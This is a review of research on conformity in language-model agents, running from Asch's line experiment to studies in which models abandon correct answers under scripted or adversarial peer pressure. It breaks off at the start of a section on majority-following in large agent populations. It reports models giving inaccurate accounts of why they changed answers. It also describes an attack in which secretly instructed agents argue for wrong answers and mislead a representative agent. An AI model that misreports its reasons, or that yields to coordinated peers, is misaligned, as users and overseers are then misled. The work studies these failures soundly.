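# Conformity, peer pressure and status hierarchies among interacting language-model agents

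## Asch's experiment, two kinds of social influence, and how both were carried over to language models

Conformity is a change in someone's answer, opinion or behaviour toward that of a group. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the early twentieth century, and computer scientists now run the same kind of experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and writes what comes next. An agent is a language model set up to act over several steps, often with memory, tools and messages from other agents. Developers increasingly run agents in groups where each one can read the others' conclusions. Agents in these groups often drop their own answer for the group's, and some groups develop leaders and followers.

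Most of this research takes its design from Asch's experiment of the 1950s and its vocabulary from two theories that psychologists and sociologists developed around the same time or soon after.

### The line experiment

Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, first reported the experiment in 1951. His fullest account, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), described the behaviour of 123 male college students.

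In Asch's experiment, seven to nine young men sat in a classroom. The experimenter showed them one card with a single vertical line and another with three, and each man in turn called out the number of the line that matched the single one. The two wrong lines were visibly too long or too short, by at least three quarters of an inch. Only one of the men was a real subject. The rest were confederates, students who had met the experimenter beforehand and agreed on their answers. On six of the 18 rounds they answered correctly, which Asch hoped would make them seem trustworthy. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all named the same wrong line. The subject sat next to last, so before he answered he had heard all but one of the others contradict what he could see. The confederates spoke firmly but, on Asch's instructions, did not argue with him, look straight at him or act surprised.

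On the critical trials the subjects erred 36.8 per cent of the time. Another 37 students, who wrote down their judgments without knowing anyone else's, erred 0.7 per cent of the time, so poor eyesight explains almost none of the difference. Individual subjects varied widely. Twenty-nine never gave a wrong answer, six gave a wrong answer on all 12 critical trials, and the others were spread between these extremes. Later writers also quote a figure of about 32 per cent, usually from the 1951 report.

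Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, also varied the number of people who contradicted the subject:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (%) | 3.6 | 13.6 | 31.8 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 31.2 |

Conformity reached nearly its full strength with three opponents, and the majority's unanimity mattered more than its size. When Asch gave the subject a partner who answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their usual rate. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), which repeated the test on language models, gives the 1951 figures as a drop from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. Errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when the partner chose a line even further off than the majority's, although nobody had spoken up for the correct line. This may be because a split group is weaker evidence, since somebody in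 it must be mistaken, or because it shows the subject that a person can disagree without anything bad happening.

When the partner joined the majority after six trials, errors rose at once to about the level of subjects who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when he instead left the room for an appointment with the dean that the experimenter had announced in advance.

Subjects also made fewer errors when the difference between the lines was larger. In a variation with 18 subjects, Asch found an error rate of 56.7 per cent when two lines differed by a quarter of an inch, 33.3 per cent at half an inch and 25.7 per cent at three quarters. At every difference he tried, some subjects still followed the majority, even when it was wrong by seven inches.

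Asch interviewed each subject immediately afterwards. A very few seemed not to know that they had followed anyone. Others had decided that the majority must be right, which Asch described as yielding at the level of judgment. One of them, a 20-year-old who yielded eight times, said he was "Visually sure I was right, judged that I certainly was wrong," though he also worried about spoiling the experimenter's statistics. A third group saw the lines clearly and never came to think the majority was correct, but went along to avoid looking peculiar. Asch described this as yielding at the level of action, which looks the same on the answer sheets as yielding at the level of judgment.

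One variation of Asch's experiment helps distinguish the two kinds of influence. Asch had 14 subjects write down their answers while the majority still answered aloud, and errors fell to 12.5 per cent, about a third of the usual rate. Much of the yielding evidently came from having to answer in front of others. The written answers were not fully private, though, since all but one of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare them with what the others said.

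### Following others as evidence, following others for acceptance

In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard, two psychologists at New York University, turned this difference into a pair of definitions that researchers still use. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* defined informational influence as influence to accept what another person says as evidence about reality, and normative influence as influence to conform to another's positive expectations. Meeting those expectations brings good feeling, and failing to meet them brings alienation. People under informational influence follow the group because they think it is probably right, while people under normative influence follow it to gain acceptance or avoid rejection.

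The two kinds of influence usually occur together, but Deutsch and Gerard pointed out that each can occur alone. A person can say things he does not believe to please his friends, or accept an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to agree with him. They also described a case with no other person in it, in which someone compares two lines in an optical illusion and then a measuring instrument that has never failed him gives the opposite result. He may well change his mind, and a wish to be liked is probably not the reason.

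To separate the two kinds of influence, they compared public answers with anonymous ones. If the others give the same answers in both cases, the subject has the same evidence, but people can hold his own answer against him only when it is public. In the public version, the subject sat face to face with three confederates, as in Asch's study. In the anonymous version, partitions hid the participants from one another, and each answered by pressing a button. Lights on the subject's panel supposedly showed what the others had chosen, but an accomplice controlled the lights.

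Over 24 critical judgments, the average subject followed the others' errors 7.08 times when face to face and 5.92 times behind the partitions. The drop was small, but Deutsch and Gerard admitted that they had not made the anonymity clear enough, and their questionnaires showed that many subjects had not understood it, so the true effect of privacy may be larger. Even behind the partitions, subjects made far more errors than people who judge lines alone, and Deutsch and Gerard took these remaining errors as a sign that subjects were using the others' answers as evidence.

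Deutsch and Gerard then tried to strengthen normative influence. They kept the partitions but told the four participants that they formed a group, and that the five most accurate of twenty such groups would win theatre tickets. Errors more than doubled, to 12.47, even though each one counted against the group. Seven of the 15 subjects mentioned an obligation to the others without being prompted, and nobody did in the version without a group. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the rise to normative influence, because they saw no reason why group members should trust one another's eyesight more than strangers did. But the prize could also have made everyone seem to be trying harder, which would make their answers better evidence. Later studies with money have not settled how incentives affect conformity. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites one in which individual incentives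 weakened conformity and another in which they strengthened it, compared with shared payoffs.

The study also found that conformity nearly vanished when subjects wrote down their own judgment before seeing the others', which matters for the design of experiments on models. Errors fell to 1.67 face to face and 1.37 behind partitions, even though the experimenter had told the subjects not to sign the sheet and said nobody would collect it.

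### Status and who defers to whom

Asch's confederates were the subject's equals, and so were Deutsch and Gerard's, but in many groups some members have higher status than others. Status is a position in a group that rests on the respect and deference others give. The sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues developed expectation states theory to explain how it arises in small groups with a common task. According to the summary in Barkett (2026), *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, members form expectations of how competent each person is at the task. Those expected to do well get more chances to speak, kinder judgements of their suggestions and more influence, and they speak with more confidence. This makes the first expectations look correct, and a stable ranking forms. The expectations often start from traits such as gender, race or occupation, even when these have no logical bearing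 on the task.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea in 1972 with pairs of enlisted Air Force men, leading each man to believe that his partner held a different rank, such as officer. The men sat apart and judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. The split was close to even, so nobody could be sure. Each man chose, learned his partner's choice and then made a final choice. The researchers predicted that men who thought their partner outranked them would abandon their first choice more often, and they measured how often each man kept it when his partner disagreed.

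The theory involves both of the kinds of influence that Deutsch and Gerard distinguished, informational and normative. A person who defers because he expects his partner to be more competent is treating the partner's choice as good evidence. But military rank does not indicate skill with rectangles, so the partner's choice is bad evidence, and the habit of trusting it comes from outside the task.

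### The experiment as a prompt

Asch himself proposed a version of his experiment without the room. The experimenter would simply tell the subject how a group of others had judged the lines, then let him write his own answer, and would compare the result with that of a group bodily present. Experiments on language models come close to this. The model whose answers the experimenter measures is the subject model, and the confederates become scripted peers, participants who exist only as lines of text that the experimenter has written. An invented example:

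> You are taking part in a study with seven other participants. Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature: (A) copper, (B) mercury or (C) zinc? Participants 1 to 7 have each answered (C). You are participant 8. Reply with one letter.

The right answer is B. To measure the peers' effect, the experimenter also asks the model the same question without the sentences about other participants. Suppose the model gets 10 of 200 such questions wrong when alone (5 per cent) and 70 wrong (35 per cent) when seven peers all give the same wrong answer. The peers have added 30 percentage points to the error rate, just as Asch's majority raised errors from 0.7 to 36.8 per cent. The test without peers is needed because a model that gets 35 per cent of the questions wrong on its own would have the same error rate without any social influence.

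The same data can yield other rates. Suppose that in 62 of the 70 errors, the model had answered correctly alone and then switched to the peers' wrong answer. Soffer and colleagues count only these switches, which gives 62 out of 200, or 31 per cent. Dividing instead by the 190 questions that the model answered correctly alone gives 33 per cent. Conformity rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

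Language models allow one thing that Asch could not do. A person who has answered a question once remembers it, but an experimenter can put an identical prompt to a model hundreds of times, each time in a fresh session, and the answers will vary because the model picks its words partly at random. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, used this to measure conformity on single questions. They replaced the lines with sentences that had a missing word, since filling in words is as natural to a language model as judging lengths is to a person. The model chose among four words 100 times alone and 100 times after reading the answers of *n* other participants, who all gave the less favoured word of a pair. If the model chose that word $k_0$ times in $N_0$ valid trials alone, and $k_n$ times in $N_n$ trials with the group,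 the conformity shift is

$$\Delta_n = \frac{k_n}{N_n} - \frac{k_0}{N_0}.$$

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) recreates Deutsch and Gerard's comparison of public and anonymous answers by changing one sentence in the prompt. The prompt places the model in an imaginary meeting of 20 people who vote on whether to display bananas or apples in a room. It assigns the model a private preference, say apples, and reports that several others favour bananas. One version adds that everyone will see each person's vote, and the other that nobody will. Neither fruit is correct, so the conformity rate is the share of 120 runs in which the model votes with the others, averaged over both directions (apples to bananas and the reverse) so that a general liking for one fruit cancels out. Bito and colleagues count the difference in this rate between the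 named and the anonymous ballot as normative conformity.

Barkett adapted Berger's status experiment to language models in the same way. Two copies of a model, or two different models, rated how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then read a description of its partner's credentials, saw both ratings and could revise its own. The deference rate is the share of trials in which a model moves its rating toward its partner's by more than 0.01. Barkett deliberately used credentials that described expertise in the task itself, whereas in Berger's experiment an airman's rank had no bearing on judging rectangles. This makes the manipulation stronger but the results harder to interpret, because a model that defers to a supposed expert may only be weighing evidence sensibly.

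Small design choices determine what a result can mean. Bito and colleagues, like Barkett, put the model's own preference or first rating in the prompt, which resembles the written commitment that made Deutsch and Gerard's subjects so resistant to conformity. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou started a new session for each trial, so their models had no earlier answer to stick to. Experimenters can also label the peers as humans, as other models, or as members of an arbitrary team, as in minimal-group experiments with people. A prompt lacks most of what made Asch's classroom uncomfortable, since no one visibly reacts when the model disagrees and it will not meet the other participants later. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou see no meaningful counterpart to social pressure in a language model, and they use "informational" and "normative" only as labels for two kinds of question.

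### Why a language model already knows the experiment

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model predicts each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text from websites, books and scientific papers. After each prediction, its internal numbers are adjusted to make the actual next word more probable. After trillions of words, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including descriptions of how people behave. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model to act as an assistant by following instructions and giving the answers preferred by raters, who are people or other models standing in for them. Post-training can also introduce new habits. Soffer and colleagues suggest, for example, that it rewards deference to humans, and that this may be why models discount the opinions of human peers less than those of other outsiders.

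The text of the first stage almost certainly includes many accounts of Asch's experiment. According to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, Asch's original article had 7,962 citations on Google Scholar by September 2023, and psychologists had replicated the line task numerous times. Introductory textbooks also describe it, usually as a lesson in conformity. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported Griggs's assessment of 20 such books. Fourteen gave the share of answers that followed the majority, but only one gave the share that defied it, which was larger. Sixteen mentioned that three quarters of the subjects yielded at least once, but none mentioned that 95 per cent resisted at least once. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) makes the same criticism, that teachers present a mixed result as a plain demonstration of conformity.

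A prompt in which seven participants in a row give an obviously wrong answer and the eighth is about to speak resembles the start of a familiar account of Asch's experiment. A model trained to continue text has learned how such accounts usually end. If it learned this from textbooks, it may make the eighth participant give in more often than Asch's students did.

When a model answers "zinc" after seven peers have said so, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have used the peers' answers as evidence, concluding that they probably outweigh its own or that it has misread the question. It may have followed a social script, a pattern of how people behave in such situations that it learned from text and can reproduce without any wish behind it. Or it may have something that works like a social motive, a lasting disposition to seek acceptance or rank for its own sake, even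 when this interferes with its other goals. The same three explanations are possible when a model defers to a high-status partner. Experimenters can't distinguish them from the model's answer alone, just as Asch couldn't tell from his answer sheets whether a student doubted his eyes or feared looking peculiar. Asch could ask the student afterwards, but a model's account of its reasons may itself be a continuation of familiar text. Experimenters can instead, for example, hide the model's answer from the peers, tell it that the peers are guessing, or penalize agreement, and see which change makes it answer "mercury" again.

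## How often language models give up their own answer to match a group

Researchers who show language models a group's answer have measured conformity rates from zero to 100 per cent, and a single model can show both extremes. With five other participants, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose the group's word in all 100 trials when it was a word the model also used on its own, and in none when the word meant something quite different. The rate also depends on how many peers there are, whether they all agree, how hard the question is and how the prompt presents it.

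### Six peers and a reasoning question

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a conformity benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions drawn from an older collection of difficult reasoning problems. Some are logic puzzles with one provable answer, and others concern language and context, where right and wrong are less clear. The paper tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Newer models have replaced all 11, so the conformity rates describe an earlier generation.

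Each model first answered every question alone. It then answered in four other conditions, each with six scripted peers who spoke before it did:

| Condition | Peers in earlier rounds | Peers in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Correct Guidance | no earlier rounds | all right |
| Wrong Guidance | no earlier rounds | all wrong, same answer |
| Trust | right | all wrong, same answer |
| Doubt | wrong | all right |

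In Trust and Doubt, the peers' record gives the model a reason to believe or disbelieve them, although nobody tells it which of their answers were right. For the three conditions that can mislead a model, the conformity rate is the share of the questions it answered correctly alone that it then gets wrong:

$$CR = \frac{|\text{right alone} \cap \text{wrong in the condition}|}{|\text{right alone}|}$$

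A model that got 2,000 questions right alone and missed 500 of those in Wrong Guidance would have a rate of 25 per cent. The independence rate is the share of the same 2,000 that the model still gets right in both Trust and Doubt. The conformity rates for eight of the models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
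| Llama3-8B | 61.1 | 54.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.3 | 31.5 | 91.2 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |

The Doubt figures are misleading as a measure of conformity. In that condition the peers finish with the right answer, so a model that was right alone errs by disagreeing with them. Weng and colleagues still count these errors as conformity, and they are the most common kind. Averaged over the largest model in each of five series, the rate was 47.2 per cent for Doubt, 31.3 for Trust and 23.5 for Wrong Guidance. The Doubt result shows that a group with a bad record can make a model abandon an answer it would otherwise have given. The formula also counts any wrong answer, whether or not the peers gave it, so it includes some errors the model would have made just by answering the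 question a second time.

Larger models usually resisted the group better. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. When six peers gave a wrong answer, Qwen2-7B abandoned nearly all its correct answers, while Qwen2-72B abandoned fewer than a third. The effect of the peers' good record did not vary consistently with size. It tripled the rate at which Llama3-70B abandoned correct answers, from 14.7 to 44.4 per cent, but lowered the rate for Gemma2-27B and Qwen2-7B.

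Weng and colleagues also varied the number of earlier rounds and how many peers agreed, using Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B. Going from one earlier round to five raised Llama3-70B's conformity rate in Trust from 33.9 to 44.4 per cent and lowered its independence rate from 35.1 to 28.6 per cent. Splitting the peers had a larger effect. With six peers always present, Llama3-70B's error rate in Doubt was 69.9 per cent when all six acted together and 32.6 per cent when only three did, and the largest drop came when the first peer dissented. In Trust, one dissenting peer instead raised Qwen2-72B's conformity rate from about 30 to 39.9 per cent.

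Two changes to the prompt reduced conformity in most cases. One replaced the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" with a description of an independent thinker, which raised the independence rate from 28.6 to 40.0 per cent for Llama3-70B and from 57.6 to 68.6 per cent for Qwen2-72B. The other asked the model to double-check its answer. This raised Llama3-70B's independence rate to 68.5 per cent, but it also raised Qwen2-72B's conformity rate in the Trust condition from 30.5 to 45.0 per cent, because the model often switched from its first answer to the majority's when rechecking.

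The researchers also questioned the models afterwards, as Asch had questioned his students. They picked 514 cases in which a model's answer had changed with peers present, and asked the model why it had chosen that answer and what it would choose now. Llama3-70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260. Qwen2-72B had changed its answer in all 260 of its cases, so its denials are poor evidence about what caused the changes.

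### Social Impact Theory and a test with pictures

Asch found that conformity rose steeply up to three opponents and then hardly at all. Social Impact Theory, which the psychologist Bibb Latane published in 1981, tries to describe such relations with a formula. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, treat influence as a force, comparable to light or gravity. It depends on the strength of the people who exert it (their status, power or ability), on their immediacy (how close they are in space or time) and on their number:

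$$\text{impact} = f(\text{strength} \times \text{immediacy} \times \text{number})$$

Because the three multiply, an increase in one has more effect when the others are high. Number also follows a rule of its own, in which each extra person adds less than the one before:

$$\text{impact} = sN^t, \qquad t < 1$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $s$ is the effect of one person in that situation. Latane and Wolf fitted the rule to a 1968 repeat of Asch's study, in which 154 high school students faced between one and seven confederates. The best fit had $s = 14$ and an exponent $t$ close to one half, so one confederate should produce conformity on 14 per cent of trials and four should produce it on 28 per cent. In another study, students at Ohio State University signed "Yes" or "No" on questionnaires that already carried up to 12 signatures for one of the answers. The best fit there was $24N^{0.38}$,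 which grows roughly as the cube root of $N$.

Asch's own data fit the formula badly. The first opponent should have the greatest effect, but one opponent hardly moved Asch's students and the third moved them most. Latane and Wolf suggest that these students trusted their eyes enough that they needed some pressure before they yielded at all. *Multi-choice opinion dynamics model based on Latane theory* (2019) adds that the theory treats people as passive and does not explain how opinions develop over time.

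Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, tested the theory on 12 open-weight models that accept images as well as text. Like Asch, they used a task with an obvious answer. The model saw a reference line, a coloured square or a box of dots, and chose which of two alternatives matched it. The researchers kept only images that the model, answering alone, got right with probability 1, so that errors would come from the peers. The prompt then reported wrong answers from up to ten other participants. The model had to reply with one letter, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to the wrong letter.

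The probability of error rose with the number of peers and came close to 1 for some models, so a model that never erred alone could err almost every time in a group. For a few large models, the probability levelled off after three or four peers, as it does for people, but for most it kept rising. Disagreement among the peers weakened the effect. The probability of error fell markedly when a fifth of the reported answers were correct, and the effect almost disappeared when half were.

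Bellina and colleagues varied the difficulty by bringing the two colours closer together in ten steps, still using only images that the model answered correctly on its own. In Qwen2.5 32B, conformity rose with difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The strength of the model's preference for the right answer did not predict conformity once the analysis accounted for difficulty, which complicates the idea that models follow others when they are unsure.

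Strength and immediacy also affected conformity as the theory predicts. Models conformed about 15 per cent more on average when the prompt described the peers as scientists, policemen or judges, and less when it described them as children or chatbots. Placing the peers far away or dating their answers earlier reduced conformity by up to about 30 per cent, and assigning the peers to the model's own group increased it. Most models also conformed more when told that other participants would see their answer.

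However, checking only the direction of the effect is a weaker test than fitting the formula. If the exponent is below one, the curve must flatten as peers are added, but most models' curves flattened little or not at all within ten peers.

### The share of peers who disagree

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, kept the group at ten peers and varied how many disagreed with the model. They wrote 45 yes-or-no questions about green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI. They assigned the model an answer, presented it in the prompt as the model's own earlier answer, and gave the percentage of its peers who had answered the opposite. The model then had to give a final yes or no. The researchers repeated each combination 30 times.

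In Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the share of changed answers followed an S-shaped curve. Few answers changed while most peers agreed with the model. In a middle range, a little more disagreement changed many of them, and with nearly all peers opposed most answers changed. The useful number is the threshold, the share of disagreeing peers at which the model changes its answer half the time. On green energy, the thresholds differed with the kind of question and with the answer the model started from:

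| Kind of question | From yes to no (%) | From no to yes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 63 | 93 |
| Beliefs | 69 | 68 |
| Intentions | 77 | 84 |
| Opinions | 80 | 62 |
| Values | 85 | 63 |

An agent that simply followed the majority would always switch its answer once more than 50 per cent of its peers disagreed with it. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when a clear majority disagreed. GPT-4o-mini, which answered a subset of the same questions, switched when about 40 to 50 per cent disagreed, so it could give up its assigned answer even when slightly more than half of its peers shared it. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the model to take its peers' responses into account.

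Mehdizadeh and Hilbert attribute the gap between the two directions to a mixture of human biases in the training text, such as giving more weight to negative information. A simpler possibility is that Gemini already favors one answer. If it would say yes when first asked whether it values green energy's benefits for society, then an assigned no would be easy to overturn and an assigned yes would be hard. It might likewise say no when first asked whether its positive feeling toward green energy comes from the financial benefits. Because the researchers assigned the first answer, their design cannot separate the group's influence from that of the model's own view.

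The thresholds explain how groups of these agents behave. The researchers connected 100 agents in networks and gave 80 of them one answer to the question about financial benefits and the other 20 the opposite answer. On that question, an agent switches from yes to no when 55 per cent of its contacts disagree, but from no to yes only when 95 per cent do. When 80 agents began with no, about 80 per cent of a typical yes agent's contacts disagreed with it, well above the 55 per cent threshold, and every run ended in agreement. When 80 agents began with yes and every agent could see all the others, about 80 per cent of a no agent's contacts disagreed with it. This was below the 95 per cent threshold, and none of the ten runs ended in agreement.

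### Ten sentences and six recent models

In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou ran their missing-word test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. They used ten sentences with one blank each. Each model first filled each blank freely 100 times, and every word it wrote at least five times counted as its own. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never written, at a near, medium or far distance in meaning from its favourite word.

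Each test question offered two of these words plus two fillers. The group had one, two, five or ten members and backed whichever of the two words the model had chosen less often when answering alone.

One sentence is about hikers who keep going up a hard climb because of stories about the view at the top, with the adjective before "view" missing. GPT-6 Sol's favourite word was "breathtaking", and "spectacular" was another of its own words. When it had to choose between them, its 100 answers for each group size were distributed as follows:

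| Participants who gave "spectacular" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model chose "breathtaking" | 100 | 91 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model chose "spectacular" | 0 | 9 | 99 | 100 | 98 |

The conformity shift with two participants is $99/100 - 0/100$, or 99 percentage points. One participant changed nine answers, and adding a second changed another ninety. When the group gave "obstructed" instead, GPT-6 Sol never followed, at any group size. It also rarely switched to "astonishing", which is close in meaning but which it had never written itself. At most one answer in 100 changed to that word with five or ten participants.

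"Breathtaking" and "spectacular" both complete the sentence well, so the model loses nothing by agreeing with the group. In this respect the task differs from Asch's, where agreeing meant giving a wrong answer. The average results over all models and sentences, with ten participants, show how much the proposed word matters:

| Word the group gave instead of the model's favourite | Shift (percentage points) | Questions with a significant rise at some group size |
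|---|---|---|
| Another of the model's own words | 49 | 31 of 36 |
| Near in meaning, never written | 30 | 38 of 60 |
| Medium, never written | 24 | 28 of 60 |
| Far, never written | 0 | 0 of 60 |

In comparisons within the same model and sentence, the models moved 14 to 19 points further toward their own words than toward near synonyms. The gap between near and medium words was small enough to be due to chance.

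The shift toward the model's own words was 22 points with one participant, grew until there were five, and then changed by less than three points between five and ten. If the number rule from Social Impact Theory held exactly, shifts of 22 points with one participant and 49 with ten would imply an exponent of about 0.35, close to the cube root from the signature study. But the same rule would give a shift of about 39 points with five participants, and the observed shift was nearly 49. The shift grows faster than the rule predicts and then levels off, much as it did with Asch's students. The average can rise smoothly even though answers to single questions change abruptly, like the one from "breathtaking" to "spectacular", because different questions can flip at different group sizes.

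The models differed widely. With ten participants, the shift toward the model's own words was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Sol conformed less with ten participants than with five on every type of question where the models as a group conformed. In a sentence about a surgeon it had described as "composed", five participants moved 60 of its answers to "collected", but ten moved only 10. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou do not explain this drop. One possible reason is that ten identical answers look more like an experiment than five do.

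Some answers moved away from the group. In one sentence, an art gallery was "almost ___" on a Saturday afternoon. Claude Sonnet 5.5, choosing between "empty" and "deserted", picked "deserted" 43 times in 100 alone but only twice after five participants had recommended it. For GPT-6 Luna, the same count rose from 50 to 83. The few shifts toward a distant word also came mostly from this sentence. When "empty" was not an option, five participants moved 15 of GPT-6 Sol's answers from "sparse" to "full". However, "almost sparse" is awkward English, so the model may have switched to "full" for reasons that had little to do with the group.

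Rajasekaran and Vasileiou infer that a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents, would move a model further from its original answer than a large crowd behind one implausible answer. They tested only single steps, so it is not known whether the steps add up.

### What holds across models, tasks and prompts

All of these experiments found some conformity, and it usually grew with the first few peers. The effect of adding more peers was less regular. In most of the image models, conformity kept rising up to ten peers, while the average for the six recent models levelled off at five. Difficult questions and plausible alternatives also increased conformity.

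Language models have no general conformity rate. Bellina and colleagues made some models almost certain to answer wrongly with ten peers or fewer. Soffer and colleagues used seven unanimous wrong peers and found an average rate of only 13.3 per cent across 12 open-weight models and nine tasks, which included a text version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, reached 40.8 per cent, and no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent. Both teams asked for answers without reasoning, so reasoning does not explain the difference. The studies used different tasks, models and measures. Bellina and colleagues recorded the probability of the wrong letter out of two, whereas Soffer and colleagues counted complete switches to the peers' answer.

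Larger models were more independent in BenchForm. Bellina and colleagues found that both small and large models conformed, and that large ones lost their advantage when the task was hard for them. These results are compatible. A large model can easily answer more of any fixed set of questions, so it resists the group more often on average, but it may be as easy to sway as a small one on a question near the limit of its ability.

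Asking a model to reason before it answers reduces conformity in some settings. When Soffer and colleagues had their models write out a chain of thought first, the average conformity rate fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. They also cite work in which reasoning made models less willing to accept a correct majority, so a lower conformity rate is not always an improvement.

The findings on allies are the least consistent. Asch's subjects conformed much less when a partner answered truthfully. A minority of correct answers helped language models resist the majority in the picture tasks, and a single peer who broke with the majority helped Llama3-70B but not Qwen2-72B. Soffer and colleagues cite a study in which one correct peer increased conformity in most of the models, and another in which a peer who gave a different wrong answer reduced it. In their own experiment, a correct ally from the same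 group as the wrong majority made no difference.

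## Majorities in debates and in large populations of agents

In most of the experiments described so far, the peers were scripted and never changed their answers. When the peers are also models that respond during the experiment, an agent that switches to the majority's answer enlarges the majority that the next agent sees. A small lead can grow this way, and a group can end in full agreement on an answer that many of its members would not have chosen alone.

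### How a debate between agents works

Developers let models debate because several models that check one another may answer better than one. In a typical debate, each agent first answers the question on its own and gives its reasons. A program then copies these answers into the other agents' prompts, and each agent reads them and either keeps or changes its answer. After a set number of rounds, or once all agents agree, the program takes the majority's answer as the group's.

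If five agents each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, a simple majority vote is right about 84 per cent of the time. If they discuss the question first and the minority always joins the majority, the group is right just as often, but its answer is always unanimous. In most of the wrong cases, two of the five agents started with the right answer, and the discussion hides this disagreement, which was the only sign that the group might be wrong. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so wrong early majorities are probably more common than this calculation suggests. Debate improves on voting only if a correct minority sometimes persuades a wrong majority with good reasons.

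In early experiments, agents in the minority often gave in. *Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents* (2023) describes a debate in which one agent answered correctly and then accepted the wrong answer of the other two. It also reports that conformity generally became more common with each round. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024), the agent that opened the discussion had an outsize influence on the group's decision. Lone dissenters were the most likely to adopt the group's answer afterwards, but dissenters with an ally also gave in most of the time, unlike the students in Asch's experiments.

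*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of agents with groups of people on a card-selection task. The agents moved toward their peers' current choices more strongly than people did. Following a majority once could turn a group's result from a loss into a gain if the majority was better, or from a gain into a loss if it was worse.

### Number, skill and length of argument

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated more than 2,500 debates on five contested topics. Agents given a neutral, centrist disposition tended to join the side with more agents or the side with more intelligent ones. Contested topics have no agreed answer, so this drift is not an error, but it gives an advantage to anyone who can supply more agents or more intelligent ones.

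In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a single exchange instead of a full debate. Five peers each chose an answer and gave a one-sentence reason, and a sixth agent, the representative, read all five and decided. The researchers secretly instructed between zero and five of the peers to argue for the same wrong answer. The questions had right answers and tested social bias, academic knowledge and the choice of software tools.

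Five honest peers generally left the representative's accuracy unchanged or improved it slightly. Most models also withstood one or two adversaries, but accuracy collapsed with three, when the adversaries became the majority. With five adversaries, Gemma3 12B's accuracy fell below 10 per cent. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, also dropped sharply with three adversaries.

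The representatives responded to the quality and length of the arguments as well as to the number of votes, although vote counting alone would produce much the same pattern. When Qwen2.5 7B faced three adversaries, its accuracy fell further if they ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. When Qwen2.5 14B was the representative, weaker adversaries reduced its accuracy less. The prompt did not identify the model behind each answer, so the representative could judge its peers only by what they wrote. Qwen2.5 14B often misled Qwen representatives more than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally more capable, so the adversaries' skill was not the only factor. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments persuade a model more when their style is like its own.

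In a test of argument length, one adversary among four honest peers gave arguments ranging from one sentence to three paragraphs. On the social-bias questions, lengthening the argument lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on questions whose text contained the answer, and almost nothing on those where the correct response was that the answer couldn't be known. Longer arguments also contain more apparent evidence, even when the adversary has invented it, so this result does not show that length alone persuades a model.

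### Two meaningless options

When agents argue, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the majority alone. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, published in *Science Advances*, describes an experiment without any arguments. The experiment drew press coverage in August 2026, including Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026). The details below come from the first version of the paper, posted as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024).

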